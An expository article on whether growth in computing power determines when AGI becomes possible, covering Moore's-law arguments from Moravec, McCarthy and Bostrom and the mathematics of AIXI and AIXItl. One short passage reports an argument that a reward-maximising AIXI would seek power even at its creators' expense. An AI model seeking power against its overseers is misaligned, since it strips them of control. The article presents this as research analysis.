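# Whether raw computing power determines when artificial general intelligence becomes possible

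## The argument that faster computers can make up for weak software

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical human. Older authors usually used "human-level AI" to mean much the same thing. Such a system needs an algorithm (a precise step-by-step procedure) and a computer that can carry out enough of the steps in a useful time. Researchers call the amount of calculation available or used "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. They measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), while twentieth-century texts often use millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

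Computing power has been getting cheaper for as long as electronic computers have existed. This trend is usually called Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel. Moore noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) pointed out that it is unclear exactly what the law covers, and proposed using the name for exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. That sense matters most for AGI, since researchers can only use machines they can afford.

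### The 2012 exchange

*The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*, a 2012 post on the online forum LessWrong, named "Moore's Law hence AI!" as the weakest argument in favour and quoted three people who had come close to making it. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge believed, largely because of the hardware trend, that greater-than-human intelligence would appear within thirty years. In 1994 Eder estimated that the human brain had about a million times the raw power of the computers of the day and expected computers to match it in about 40 years. In 1977 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected adequate hardware in ten years and thinking machines at about the same time, provided that software kept pace. The post objected that people who make such predictions very rarely try to show why a computer with the speed or memory of a brain would become intelligent. Moravec did briefly consider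 software, but anyone who thinks software matters should model its progress too.

One commenter defended the argument, saying that there is good theoretical reason to expect some existing algorithms to produce something like AGI once hardware passes a certain threshold. The commenter's example was AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, the ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXItl considers only programs up to a fixed length that run for at most a fixed time per step, so each step requires a finite amount of computation. The commenter agreed that software was the bottleneck, but held that more computing power could compensate for it. In the commenter's view, any consistent improvement in hardware, even if it wasn't exponential, would eventually cross the threshold, making AGI "just a matter of time".

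Written out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some algorithm already known would amount to AGI on a fast enough computer.
2. The compute this algorithm needs is finite, and it stays the same as long as the algorithm does.
3. Available compute keeps growing until it passes that amount.
4. Therefore AGI becomes feasible at some date even if nobody improves the software.
5. Better software can only lower the amount needed, so it can bring the date forward but cannot push it back.

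People use this reasoning to defend three claims of very different strength. The *possibility claim* is that, given enough compute, some known algorithm would amount to AGI. Someone can accept this and still think the amount needed is absurdly large. The *timing claim* is that growth in compute largely determines when AGI arrives. The steps above do not establish this, because they leave the threshold unquantified and give at most a latest date. The *contribution claim* is that more compute brings AGI nearer even when software is the scarcer input. This can be true even if every known algorithm, including AIXItl, is useless in practice.

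In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg reconstructed an argument for the timing claim that they found in Moravec, Vinge and the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. According to this argument, hardware growth will make processing power beyond that of the human brain inexpensive within several decades. People will then probably develop the software within two more decades, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. The argument includes no known algorithm, and its date depends on a guess about how fast programmers would respond to cheap hardware. Sandberg's summary of the same argument on his blog, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), allowed thirty years for developing the software instead of twenty.

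### Exponential growth against a combinatorial explosion

A commenter on LessWrong replied that Moore's law cannot make AIXI-style brute force work, because a few more factors of ten will not overcome a combinatorial explosion. Such an explosion occurs when a search must try every combination of its parts. Ten yes-or-no choices give about a thousand combinations, and 300 give more than there are atoms in the visible universe. The defender of the argument answered that if algorithms stand still, the amount of computation required is fixed, even with a combinatorial explosion. Improving hardware must then narrow the gap, and the only question is how many doublings it takes to close it. Another comment expressed doubt that the whole visible universe, at the greatest efficiency physics allows, holds enough computing power for a reasonable AIXI-like algorithm.

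The two sides were partly addressing different questions. In a combinatorial explosion, the computation required grows with the size of the problem, whereas hardware power grows with time. For a problem of fixed size, the computation required stays the same as hardware improves, so the defender's arithmetic is right. But a gap can keep narrowing without ever closing. Each extra yes-or-no choice requires another doubling of hardware power, so a search over 1,000 choices needs about 1,000 more doublings than a search over none. At one doubling every two years, that would take 2,000 years of unbroken growth.

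Exponential growth in computing power very probably has to end unless new physics is discovered. Bostrom observed that the speed of light limits any expansion into space to growth with roughly the cube of time. A thousand doublings multiply computing power by about 10^301. Under cubic growth, the elapsed time would have to grow by a factor of about 10^100 to produce the same increase. Premise 3 therefore needs much more than "consistent improvement", because the growth has to last until computing power reaches the threshold. This condition is severe for AIXItl, because the computation it needs roughly doubles with every bit added to the permitted program length.

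### A threshold model

A simple model holds the three claims together. Let C(t) be the compute available to AI developers at time t, and S(t) the quality of the best software known at that time. Let R(S) be the compute that AGI requires with software of quality S, so that R falls as S rises. AGI becomes feasible at the date T when compute first covers the requirement:

T = the first t at which C(t) ≥ R(S(t))

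The possibility claim then means that R is finite for software that somebody already knows how to write. The timing claim also requires that R(S(t)) be known fairly well and change either little or predictably, so that C(t) mostly determines T. The contribution claim requires only that a higher C makes T earlier.

"Software is the bottleneck" usually means that known algorithms are wasteful, and that a good idea would reduce R by more than any affordable purchase of chips would raise C. Compute still matters in that case, because the condition compares C with R, and a tenfold rise in C helps exactly as much as a tenfold fall in R. Programmers often use extra computing power in place of more efficient software. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated that a vision task written in interpreted Lisp, which was easier to write, would need 10 to 100 times as many machines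 as the same task in hand-written machine code.

A reader commenting on *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI* quoted Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, on why computing power makes the design problem easier. Faster computers let researchers search larger spaces of programs for good algorithms. They also let researchers settle for less efficient algorithms, which are more numerous. In the model, the second effect enlarges the set of programs that would work, those with R(S) no greater than C, while the first makes S itself depend on C. Another participant called Legg's point trivially true and asked what it adds to the observation that AGI is closer today than yesterday. That is a fair question, since knowing that computing power contributes doesn't tell us how much closer AGI is. But a thought experiment from the same thread gives the point some weight.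 If hardware had stayed at the level of the 1970s, even the most efficient algorithms for human-level AI that people could find might well have been too demanding to experiment with.

Compute does become irrelevant in this model when two conditions hold. First, R is infinite for all known software, because some idea is missing without which no speed would be enough. Second, finding that idea brings R below the compute that already exists. AGI then becomes feasible on the day someone has the idea, and any extra chips bought beforehand made no difference unless they helped someone find it. Researchers call this a hardware overhang, meaning that computers are already fast enough for a capability whose software nobody has found.

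Eder's figures give a shortfall of a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings (2^20 is 1,048,576). Hardware alone would close it in 40 years at one doubling every two years, or in 10 years if compute grew fourfold a year, which is two doublings. Software progress shortens the wait by reducing the compute required. If compute doubles h times a year and the requirement halves s times a year, the wait is 20/(h + s) years.

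| Growth of available compute | Fall in the compute required | Years to close a millionfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | None | 40 |
| Fourfold a year | None | 10 |
| Doubles every two years | Halves every two years | 20 |
| Doubles every two years | Fourfold a year | 8 |
| None | Fourfold a year | 10 |

In the last two rows, software accounts for most of the progress, yet slow hardware growth still shortens the wait from ten years to eight. The timing claim also depends on knowing R. In this example, if the estimate of R is too low by a factor of a thousand, AGI arrives about 20 years later than predicted with slow hardware growth and five years later with fast growth.

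The same calculation can be done in dollars instead of operations. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) used estimates of the human brain's computing speed that implied a price between $1,000 and $1 billion an hour at 2015 prices. The post assumed that organisations would wait until the price fell to between $100,000 and $1 million. In the worst case, the price had to fall by about four factors of ten, which at 12 years each gave a rough upper bound of 2063. The middle of the range gave a date of "approximately now", in 2017, when no AGI existed. The post did not predict that AGI would follow at once, on the grounds that training a system takes far more compute than running it. But the dates vary widely even before accounting for missing software.

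### Early positions on hardware and software

Moravec worked at Stanford in the 1970s under John McCarthy, a founder of AI research. McCarthy had started the Stanford AI project in 1963, and Open Philanthropy (2016) cites Moravec's later statement that its goal was to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Work on computer vision convinced Moravec that computers were far too weak for this. In his 1976 essay, he estimated that they fell short of intelligent nervous systems by a factor of about a million. He believed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known but that nobody could run them, so researchers spent their time looking for methods that needed less computing power and might not exist. He compared the problem to flight, which is very hard with a weak engine but much easier to refine once a clumsy aeroplane is in the air: "With enough power anything will fly."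 In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) added that the field had stopped discussing the problem, partly from wishful thinking and partly for fear of losing its funding.

McCarthy replied in a short file, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec had asked for. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough. He called Moravec's statement about known brute-force solutions "simply false". On Moravec's own figures, fully processing one picture of 1,000 by 1,000 points would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy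 argued that he should have been able to demonstrate a brute-force solution to vision, if one existed, even if it ran slowly.

This is a good test because a slow computer can explain why a program cannot keep up with a camera, but not why there is no program. Moravec partly answers this in his essay by arguing that more power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment. Few people would get far with such experiments at 44 hours a picture. McCarthy, the leading sceptic about hardware, granted that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the millionfold increase, so even he gave some support to the claim that more power would contribute.

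McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, still held that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He reported that most researchers believed AI needed new fundamental ideas, and so nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. In a set of slides, he answered "No" when asking whether there is a Moore's law for AI, and wrote that human-level AI might take 5 years or 500. This view is the overhang case of the threshold model, and if it is right, the timing claim fails altogether. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled it as the standard view of the 1970s, along with McCarthy's joke that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought the view was at best half right. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he allowed that existing hardware might plausibly be enough for reasoning, but called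 the idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". General computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but according to Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, AI researchers moved to ever cheaper machines, so the power behind a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS and the field made little progress. After 1990 the figure doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars across the country. From an estimate of the brain's processing power, he expected cheap machines to match it in the 2020s. The match in timing between computing power and AI progress is striking, but it does not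 separate the effect of hardware from other causes. The tight budgets that kept the machines small presumably slowed the research in other ways, and the programs of the 1990s also relied much more on learning from examples, although Moravec attributed that change to faster machines too.

Chess researchers had kept their access to the largest computers, and their programs improved until one defeated the world champion in 1997. Moravec credited a few good ideas and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. McCarthy did not dispute the role of speed, but he complained that chess programs were "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", and took this as proof that their designers did not know how humans play. Yet that substitution supports the hardware argument, at least within one narrow game. McCarthy's counterexample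 was Go, which programs still played very badly in 2007 despite considerable effort. In 2016 a program beat one of the best human players, but it used new learning methods as well as far more compute, so Go does not settle the question in either man's favor.

Bostrom took a position between them. He argued in 1998 that the AI projects of the 1970s could not have succeeded on the hardware they had, so their failure is no evidence against later success. But he treated software as a separate requirement with its own timetable, and offered "a wild guess" that neuroscience would need about fifteen years to learn enough about the brain's principles for programmers to copy them. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* made a case for expecting superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, within the first third of this century. Another of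 his papers, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, called human-level hardware almost certain well before 2050 but the software problem harder to analyse rigorously. In a 2008 postscript to *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. By 2008 the fastest supercomputer had already passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power.

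## AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power

AIXItl, the algorithm that the hardware argument relied on in 2012, is a cut-down version of AIXI, which has no limit on computation. AIXI is therefore the most favourable test of the possibility claim. If unlimited computing power would not make AIXI generally intelligent, an argument based on it fails however fast chips become.

Unlimited computation makes some problems trivial. A program with no time limit can play perfect chess by following every line of play to its end. But Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, pointed out that driving a car or surviving in nature would still be hard, because nobody had stated precisely what the problem is. Unlike a chess programmer, who knows the rules, a driver must learn from experience how roads and pedestrians behave. Hutter offered AIXI as both a mathematical definition of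 the problem and its solution.

### Actions, observations and rewards

AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent, meaning it learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In each cycle k, the agent sends an action a_k to its environment, which returns a percept e_k consisting of an observation o_k and a reward r_k. For a robot, the action might be a motor command, the observation a camera image, and the reward a number that its owner types in. A policy is a rule that picks the next action based on the whole history so far. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over the agent's lifetime of m cycles.

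If the designer knows the environment, meaning the probability of every percept after every history and action, then finding the best policy takes only computation. A program can list all possible futures and work backwards from the last cycle, choosing the best action at each point. Hutter considered this part unremarkable. The difficulty is that the environment is unknown, so he used a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

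### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol of a sequence by averaging over all computer programs consistent with the data, giving shorter programs more weight. It requires a choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long receives the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), which is the chance of producing exactly that program by tossing a coin for each bit. The weight of a string x is then

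M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

and the probability that the next bit is 1 equals M(x1)/M(x).

Suppose that the data so far are 010101, and pretend that only three programs print a string with this beginning.

| Program | Length | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 forever | 5 bits | 8/256 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then 1s forever | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1 |
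| Print 010101, then 0s forever | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0 |

The weights add up to 10/256, and programs with a combined weight of 9/256 continue with 0, so the predicted probability of a 0 is 90%. If a 0 follows, the second program is ruled out, and the probability that a 1 comes next is 8/9. The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as a formula, but every explanation that fits the data still affects the prediction.

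The theory comes with a strong guarantee. Let μ be the true probability distribution behind the data, and let K(μ) be its complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. At each step there is a gap between the predicted probability and the true one. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if one squares these gaps and adds them up over an endless sequence, the expected total is at most

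½ · ln 2 · K(μ), or about 0.35 K(μ),

apart from a constant that depends on the machine. An infinite sum can stay finite only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities. Hutter later bounded the number of wrong predictions. If someone who knows μ would make E errors, Solomonoff induction is expected to make at most 2 ln 2 · K(μ) + 2√(E · ln 2 · K(μ)) more. For a sequence that a 1,000-bit program fully determines, E is zero and the expected number of errors is below 1,400, however long the sequence runs. If the data are so noisy that the informed predictor makes a million errors, the excess is at most about 54,000, or some 5%.

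This bound holds for any environment whose probabilities a program can compute, with no other assumptions about the world. It depends on the length of the environment's description, K(μ), but not on how long that description takes to run. K(μ) may be enormous for the real world, however, and the bound doesn't specify when the errors will occur.

### The AIXI equation

AIXI joins this method of prediction to the search for the best action. In cycle k it chooses

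a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ_{q : q(a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The letter q stands for a program that might be the environment, taking in actions and putting out percepts. The last sum includes every q that would answer the actions a_1 to a_m with the percepts e_1 to e_m. Since the history up to cycle k is fixed, this excludes programs that contradict the agent's experience. Each remaining program has the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), as in Solomonoff induction. The square bracket contains the total reward from now to the end of the agent's life. The alternating max and Σ signs describe the planning, in which the agent takes the best action at each of its turns and averages over the percepts that the environment might return. "Arg max" means that AIXI performs the action with the highest result.

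AIXI can explore without being specifically programmed to do so, as a small example shows. An agent can press a left or a right button, and only two programs fit its experience so far. Under both, the left button gives a reward of 0.2. The right button gives 0 under program A, which has 5 bits, and 1 under program B, which has 8 bits. A therefore has eight times the weight of B. With one cycle left, the right button has an expected reward of 1/9, or about 0.11, so AIXI presses left. With ten cycles left, pressing left every time gives a total reward of 2.0. Pressing right once and then keeping to whichever button is better gives 1.8 if A is true and 10 if B is true, for a weighted average of about 2.7, so AIXI tries the right button.

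Hutter expected AIXI to be "universally optimal" and argued that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He also noted that nothing like the error bound for prediction can hold for an agent that acts, because one wrong action can permanently rule out every good outcome, while a wrong prediction adds only one error. If the first action leads to lasting reward in one possible world and to lasting misery in another, the agent cannot work out beforehand which world it is in, however much computing power it has.

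### Why no computer can run AIXI

Computing M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs print x. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, and no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will eventually print x. Suppose that, in the example of 010101, a fourth program of only 4 bits has run for a billion steps without any output. If it eventually prints 0101011, it adds a weight of 16/256, and the probability that the next bit is 1 jumps from 10% to 65%.

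*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof that M is incomputable. If a program could compute M, a second program could use it to print, at every step, a bit to which M assigns a probability of at most one half. The weight of the first t bits of this sequence would then be at most 2^(−t), which shrinks towards zero as t grows. But a program of fixed length prints the sequence, so the weight can never fall below a fixed positive number, which contradicts the assumption that M is computable. Leike and Hutter used a similar argument to show that AIXI is incomputable. If AIXI were computable, there would be a computable environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and full reward forever once it does anything else. AIXI would learn that its own policy earns nothing there and would then choose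 an action different from the one AIXI chooses, which is a contradiction.

Some incomputable quantities are limit computable, which means a program can approach them by repeatedly revising its answer and eventually settling on the right one. Such a program is called an "anytime algorithm" because its user can stop it at any moment and take the current answer. Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−ℓ(p)) to its estimate of M(x) whenever a program p finishes printing x, so the estimate rises towards the true value. A prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, so it can move up or down, as in the example with the fourth program.

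Exact AIXI is harder than this. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that it is not even limit computable, for two reasons. Two actions may have exactly equal value, and confirming a tie is harder than finding the larger of two unequal values. Also, with an unlimited lifetime, the original definition counts rewards only in futures that go on forever, although some of the programs stop producing percepts. Leike and Hutter removed both obstacles by accepting any agent whose expected reward always stays within a small margin ε of the optimum, and by counting the rewards that arrive before an environment stops. The resulting agent is limit computable for every universal machine. An anytime algorithm can therefore produce near-optimal behaviour with enough computation, but its user never learns whether it has run long enough.

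This partly supports the possibility claim. Anybody can write the algorithm down. An agent with a fixed lifetime and finitely many possible actions and percepts has finitely many possible histories, so some finite number of steps is enough for all of them. The threshold in the hardware argument then exists, but nobody knows its value. Leike and Hutter also proved that for some universal machines even the near-optimal agent is incomputable, and in those cases no program can calculate a sufficient number of steps in advance. AIXItl avoids this problem because its limits are fixed.

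### A measure of intelligence without a price

AIXI's claim to general intelligence depends on what the word means. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their measure scores a policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

where ν runs over all computable environments and V(π, ν) is the expected reward of π in ν, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simple environments count for more. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, since it maximises exactly this average. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use the measure to place human-level AGI on a continuum with AIXI at its upper end. They describe algorithms that approach AIXI from below and improve with more computation, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing compute for merely linear gains in score.

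The formula doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses, and one can object that efficiency belongs in the definition of intelligence. On this view, intelligence is largely the ability to find good answers without trying everything, so an agent that tries everything has avoided the problem. McCarthy similarly complained that chess programs substitute computation for understanding. A result by Leike and Hutter strengthens the objection. Because later rewards count for less and less, a lookup table that stores AIXI's actions for the first k cycles can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if k is large enough, yet few people would call a table intelligent.

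Whether this weakens the possibility claim depends on how one defines AGI. If the definition concerns only what a system can do, a system that works by brute force qualifies. Efficiency still matters, since a system that needs a year to decide when to brake cannot drive a car. But the hardware argument already accounts for efficiency in the amount of compute required. The lookup table also shows that the existence of a suitable program proves very little, because a table of good actions exists for any finite lifetime but nobody knows what its entries should be.

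### The choice of universal machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, but this hardly matters for prediction. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes K(μ), and therefore the error bound, by at most a constant.

No such result holds for AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed this by constructing machines that make AIXI behave absurdly. One kind of machine gives AIXI what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a machine on which a very short program describes a world that looks normal while the agent follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. Suppose the two-button example also includes a 2-bit program under which the left button gives 0.2 as usual, but pressing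 the right one ends all reward. This program has eight times the weight of program A. Over ten cycles, trying the right button now has an expected return of about 0.33, compared with 2.0 for pressing left, and a longer lifetime does not reverse the order. AIXI therefore presses left forever and never gets the evidence that would refute the 2-bit program.

A predictor avoids this trap because it sees the next symbol whatever it guesses, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of its own actions. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin. On another of their machines, all actions look equally good throughout the agent's lifetime. The Legg-Hutter score has a similar problem, because its weights come from the same kind of machine.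 An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when the weights come from another, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for each one, some environment rewards it and punishes the others. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

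These theorems prove that bad machines exist, but not that AIXI would misbehave on a machine modelled on an ordinary programming language. Leike and Hutter call their own constructions unnatural, though nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require that two machines be able to imitate each other with short translation programs, but a machine with a simple dogma passes that test. For example, a machine that makes AIXI give up its policy only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward needs just 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

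Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that this agent's expected reward converges to the best achievable, whichever universal machine supplied the initial weights. But this is little reassurance if the agent has meanwhile fallen into a trap, where even the best remaining policy earns little. Leike and Hutter make the same criticism of an earlier agent, BayesExp, which has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

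A narrower version of the claim that enough computing power makes AGI possible still holds, because AGI does not have to perform well in every computable world. It requires a machine whose short programs suit this world reasonably well. This condition is modest, but AIXI's mathematics does not specify a way to meet it, so choosing the right starting assumptions remains part of the software problem.

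### Experience and reward

AIXI starts out ignorant even with a well-chosen machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 book-length work, remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by universal AI, although Google's self-driving system would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

More computation helps an agent draw conclusions from its data, but it does not supply the data. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that some agents start with a good deal of knowledge about the Earth, while AIXI starts with none. The error bound for prediction leads to the same conclusion, because it allows for a number of mistakes proportional to K(μ) even for a predictor with unlimited computing power.

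Genewein and colleagues reply that this comparison is unfair because AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a trained system should be compared with AIXI trained on the same data. A specialised system may still do better on a narrow set of tests, but AIXI must eventually overtake it as the range of tasks widens. This reply is convincing within its limits, and people have already recorded vast amounts of text and video that such an agent could learn from. But as Genewein and colleagues also note, an agent cannot always learn how to act from records of what others did. The possibility claim should therefore read "given enough compute and suitable experience".

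The reward also has to come from outside the agent. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) observe that standard AIXI models only agents that maximise an external reward signal. They argue that this drive would lead AIXI to seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose to give. Their own version replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible history, and they prove that an optimal policy exists for a broad class of such functions. Somebody still has to write the function, and computing power does not help decide what it should be.

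### An agent outside its own world

AIXI considers only environments that a program can simulate. Because AIXI itself is incomputable, its hypotheses do not include a world that contains AIXI. The equation treats the agent as separate from the world, connected to it only by actions and percepts, and assumes that the agent will choose the best action in every later cycle. An action that damaged the agent's own computer would break that assumption.

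The same gap appears when AIXI's environment includes a second AIXI. AIXI's predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only if the true environment is among its hypotheses, a condition that theorists call a grain of truth, and here that condition fails. Adding the second agent to the hypotheses does not help, because each agent's best policy depends on its hypotheses about the other, so every addition changes the policy that needed to be included.

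*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, describes several ways for AIXI-like agents to reason about agents of their own kind. Earlier researchers used a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device, to build a class of environments large enough to include such agents. A variant called Self-AIXI also predicts its own future actions, but it keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the world. Meulemans and colleagues merge the two models. Their agent holds beliefs about whole "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, and they prove that suitable universal versions can predict one another consistently. Such an agent can treat its own decision as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma,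 each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself can expect the copy to choose as it does, and so it can cooperate.

Merging the two models is not enough. Meulemans and colleagues report that Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied an agent that applies ordinary Solomonoff induction to actions and percepts together. The agent's hypotheses still did not include its own behaviour, and it failed to learn from certain incomputable sequences. The successful constructions need reflective oracles or a new kind of universal predictor, so they fix the ideal theory but do not provide a program that a faster computer could run.

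How much this matters for AGI is less clear. A program that runs on a real computer is computable, so the set of all computable environments includes worlds that contain it. But an agent that can simulate only programs that need less computation than it does will still leave out those worlds. Faster hardware does not remove this limit, because an agent that uses the extra speed also takes more computation to simulate.

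## What a time-limited AIXI would cost to run

AIXItl is a complete program that a computer could start running today, once someone chooses its limits. The main limits are the maximum length l of the programs it considers and the maximum time t that each may use per cycle. The hardware argument depends on how much computation AIXItl needs when those limits are large enough to include an intelligent program.

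### Universal search

Suppose two algorithms might solve a problem and nobody knows which is faster. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide, suggests running both at half speed and stopping when either one finishes. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster algorithm alone. Universal search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973, extends the idea to all possible programs. It gives a program of l bits a fraction 2^(−l) of the computer's time, so a program that would solve the problem in t steps on its own does so after about 2^l · t steps of the search.

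For example, a 3-bit program that needs 100 steps gets an eighth of the time and finishes after 800 steps. A 10-bit program that needs only 10 steps finishes after 10,240. Adding one bit to a program's length delays it as much as doubling its running time, so the search time can be expressed in bits as l + log2 t, where l is the program's length in bits and t is the number of steps it needs. For a 100-bit program that runs for a billion steps, this comes to about 130 bits, so the search takes about 2^130 steps.

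An ordinary computer cannot run infinitely many programs at once, so it runs them one after another in rounds, doubling the time limit each round. According to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), redoing the work of earlier rounds raises the factor from 2^l to 2^(l+1).

Because the factor is the same for small and large instances of a problem, theorists can call universal search as fast as the best possible program, apart from a constant. But the constant can be enormous. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber quotes Levin as joking, "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite."

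Universal search also needs a quick way to check answers, because most programs print nonsense. Someone factoring a large number, for example, can check a proposed answer by multiplying the factors together. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, pointed out that reinforcement learning has no such check. No quick test shows whether a program will drive a car well for the next ten years. AIXItl uses mathematical proof instead.

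### How AIXItl chooses an action

*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) introduced AIXItl as a computable substitute for AIXI. Hutter (2003) was not satisfied with the obvious construction, which keeps the AIXI equation and drops every environment program that is too long or too slow. The agent would still have to work through every sequence of future actions and percepts, and it would be guaranteed to outperform only agents that plan in the same exhaustive way. Such agents play chess very badly under a reasonable time limit.

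AIXItl therefore searches through agents instead of environments. Each candidate program reads the history, proposes an action, and estimates the total reward that will follow. AIXItl performs the action with the highest estimate. A useless program could always win by printing an enormous number, so AIXItl admits a program only if there is a proof that its estimate never exceeds its true value. The true value is the expected reward that AIXI's weighted average over environments assigns to the program's policy.

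Hutter's algorithm has nine steps, which come down to the following.

1. Write out every string of l_P bits, where l_P is a third limit, and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overestimates its value.
2. Keep the programs with such proofs, and discard any that are longer than l bits.
3. Modify the remaining programs so that one that takes more than t steps in a cycle gets an estimate of zero and an arbitrary action.
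4. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history so far.
5. Perform the action of the program with the highest estimate, receive the next percept, and return to step 4.

Suppose one program proposes braking with an estimate of 9, and another proposes steering left with an estimate of 6. A third proposes accelerating with an estimate of 500, but AIXItl discarded it during the setup because no proof supports that estimate. AIXItl therefore brakes. In the next cycle it may follow a different program.

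The true value is incomputable, but a candidate can approximate it from below, much as a computer approximates Solomonoff's M(x). If rewards are never negative, the candidate can run some of the environments for a limited time and add up the weighted rewards found so far, and this sum can't exceed the true value. Hutter expected AIXItl to behave more and more like AIXI as all three limits grow.

### The optimality theorem and its costs

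Take any agent program of at most l bits that uses at most t steps per cycle, and suppose that some proof of at most l_P bits shows that it never overestimates its value. Hutter's theorem is that AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as this program's, in every cycle and after every possible history. The computation has two parts:

- the setup takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, because there are 2^(l_P) strings to check and each check takes about l_P² steps
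- each cycle takes on the order of 2^l · t steps.

The theorem does not establish that an intelligent program exists within the limits. Hutter assumed that a powerful enough general-purpose computer can behave intelligently, and called this assumption "the very basis of AI". If some machine can outperform human intelligence, then AIXItl can too, though it may take longer by a very large constant factor. AIXItl alone therefore doesn't establish the first premise of the possibility claim. The claim also needs the assumption that a suitable program exists, and a proof about that program's estimates.

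Even modest limits require an enormous amount of computation. If programs are limited to 100 bits (l) and a billion steps per cycle (t), each cycle takes about 10^39 steps. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need 40 trillion years to choose one action. If proofs can be up to 1,000 bits long (l_P), the setup takes about 10^307 steps.

Hutter acknowledged that the setup normally takes by far the most computation, since a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. Given an encrypted message, AIXItl could in theory find the key once and for all during the setup, but he conceded that no practical amount of setup time would be enough.

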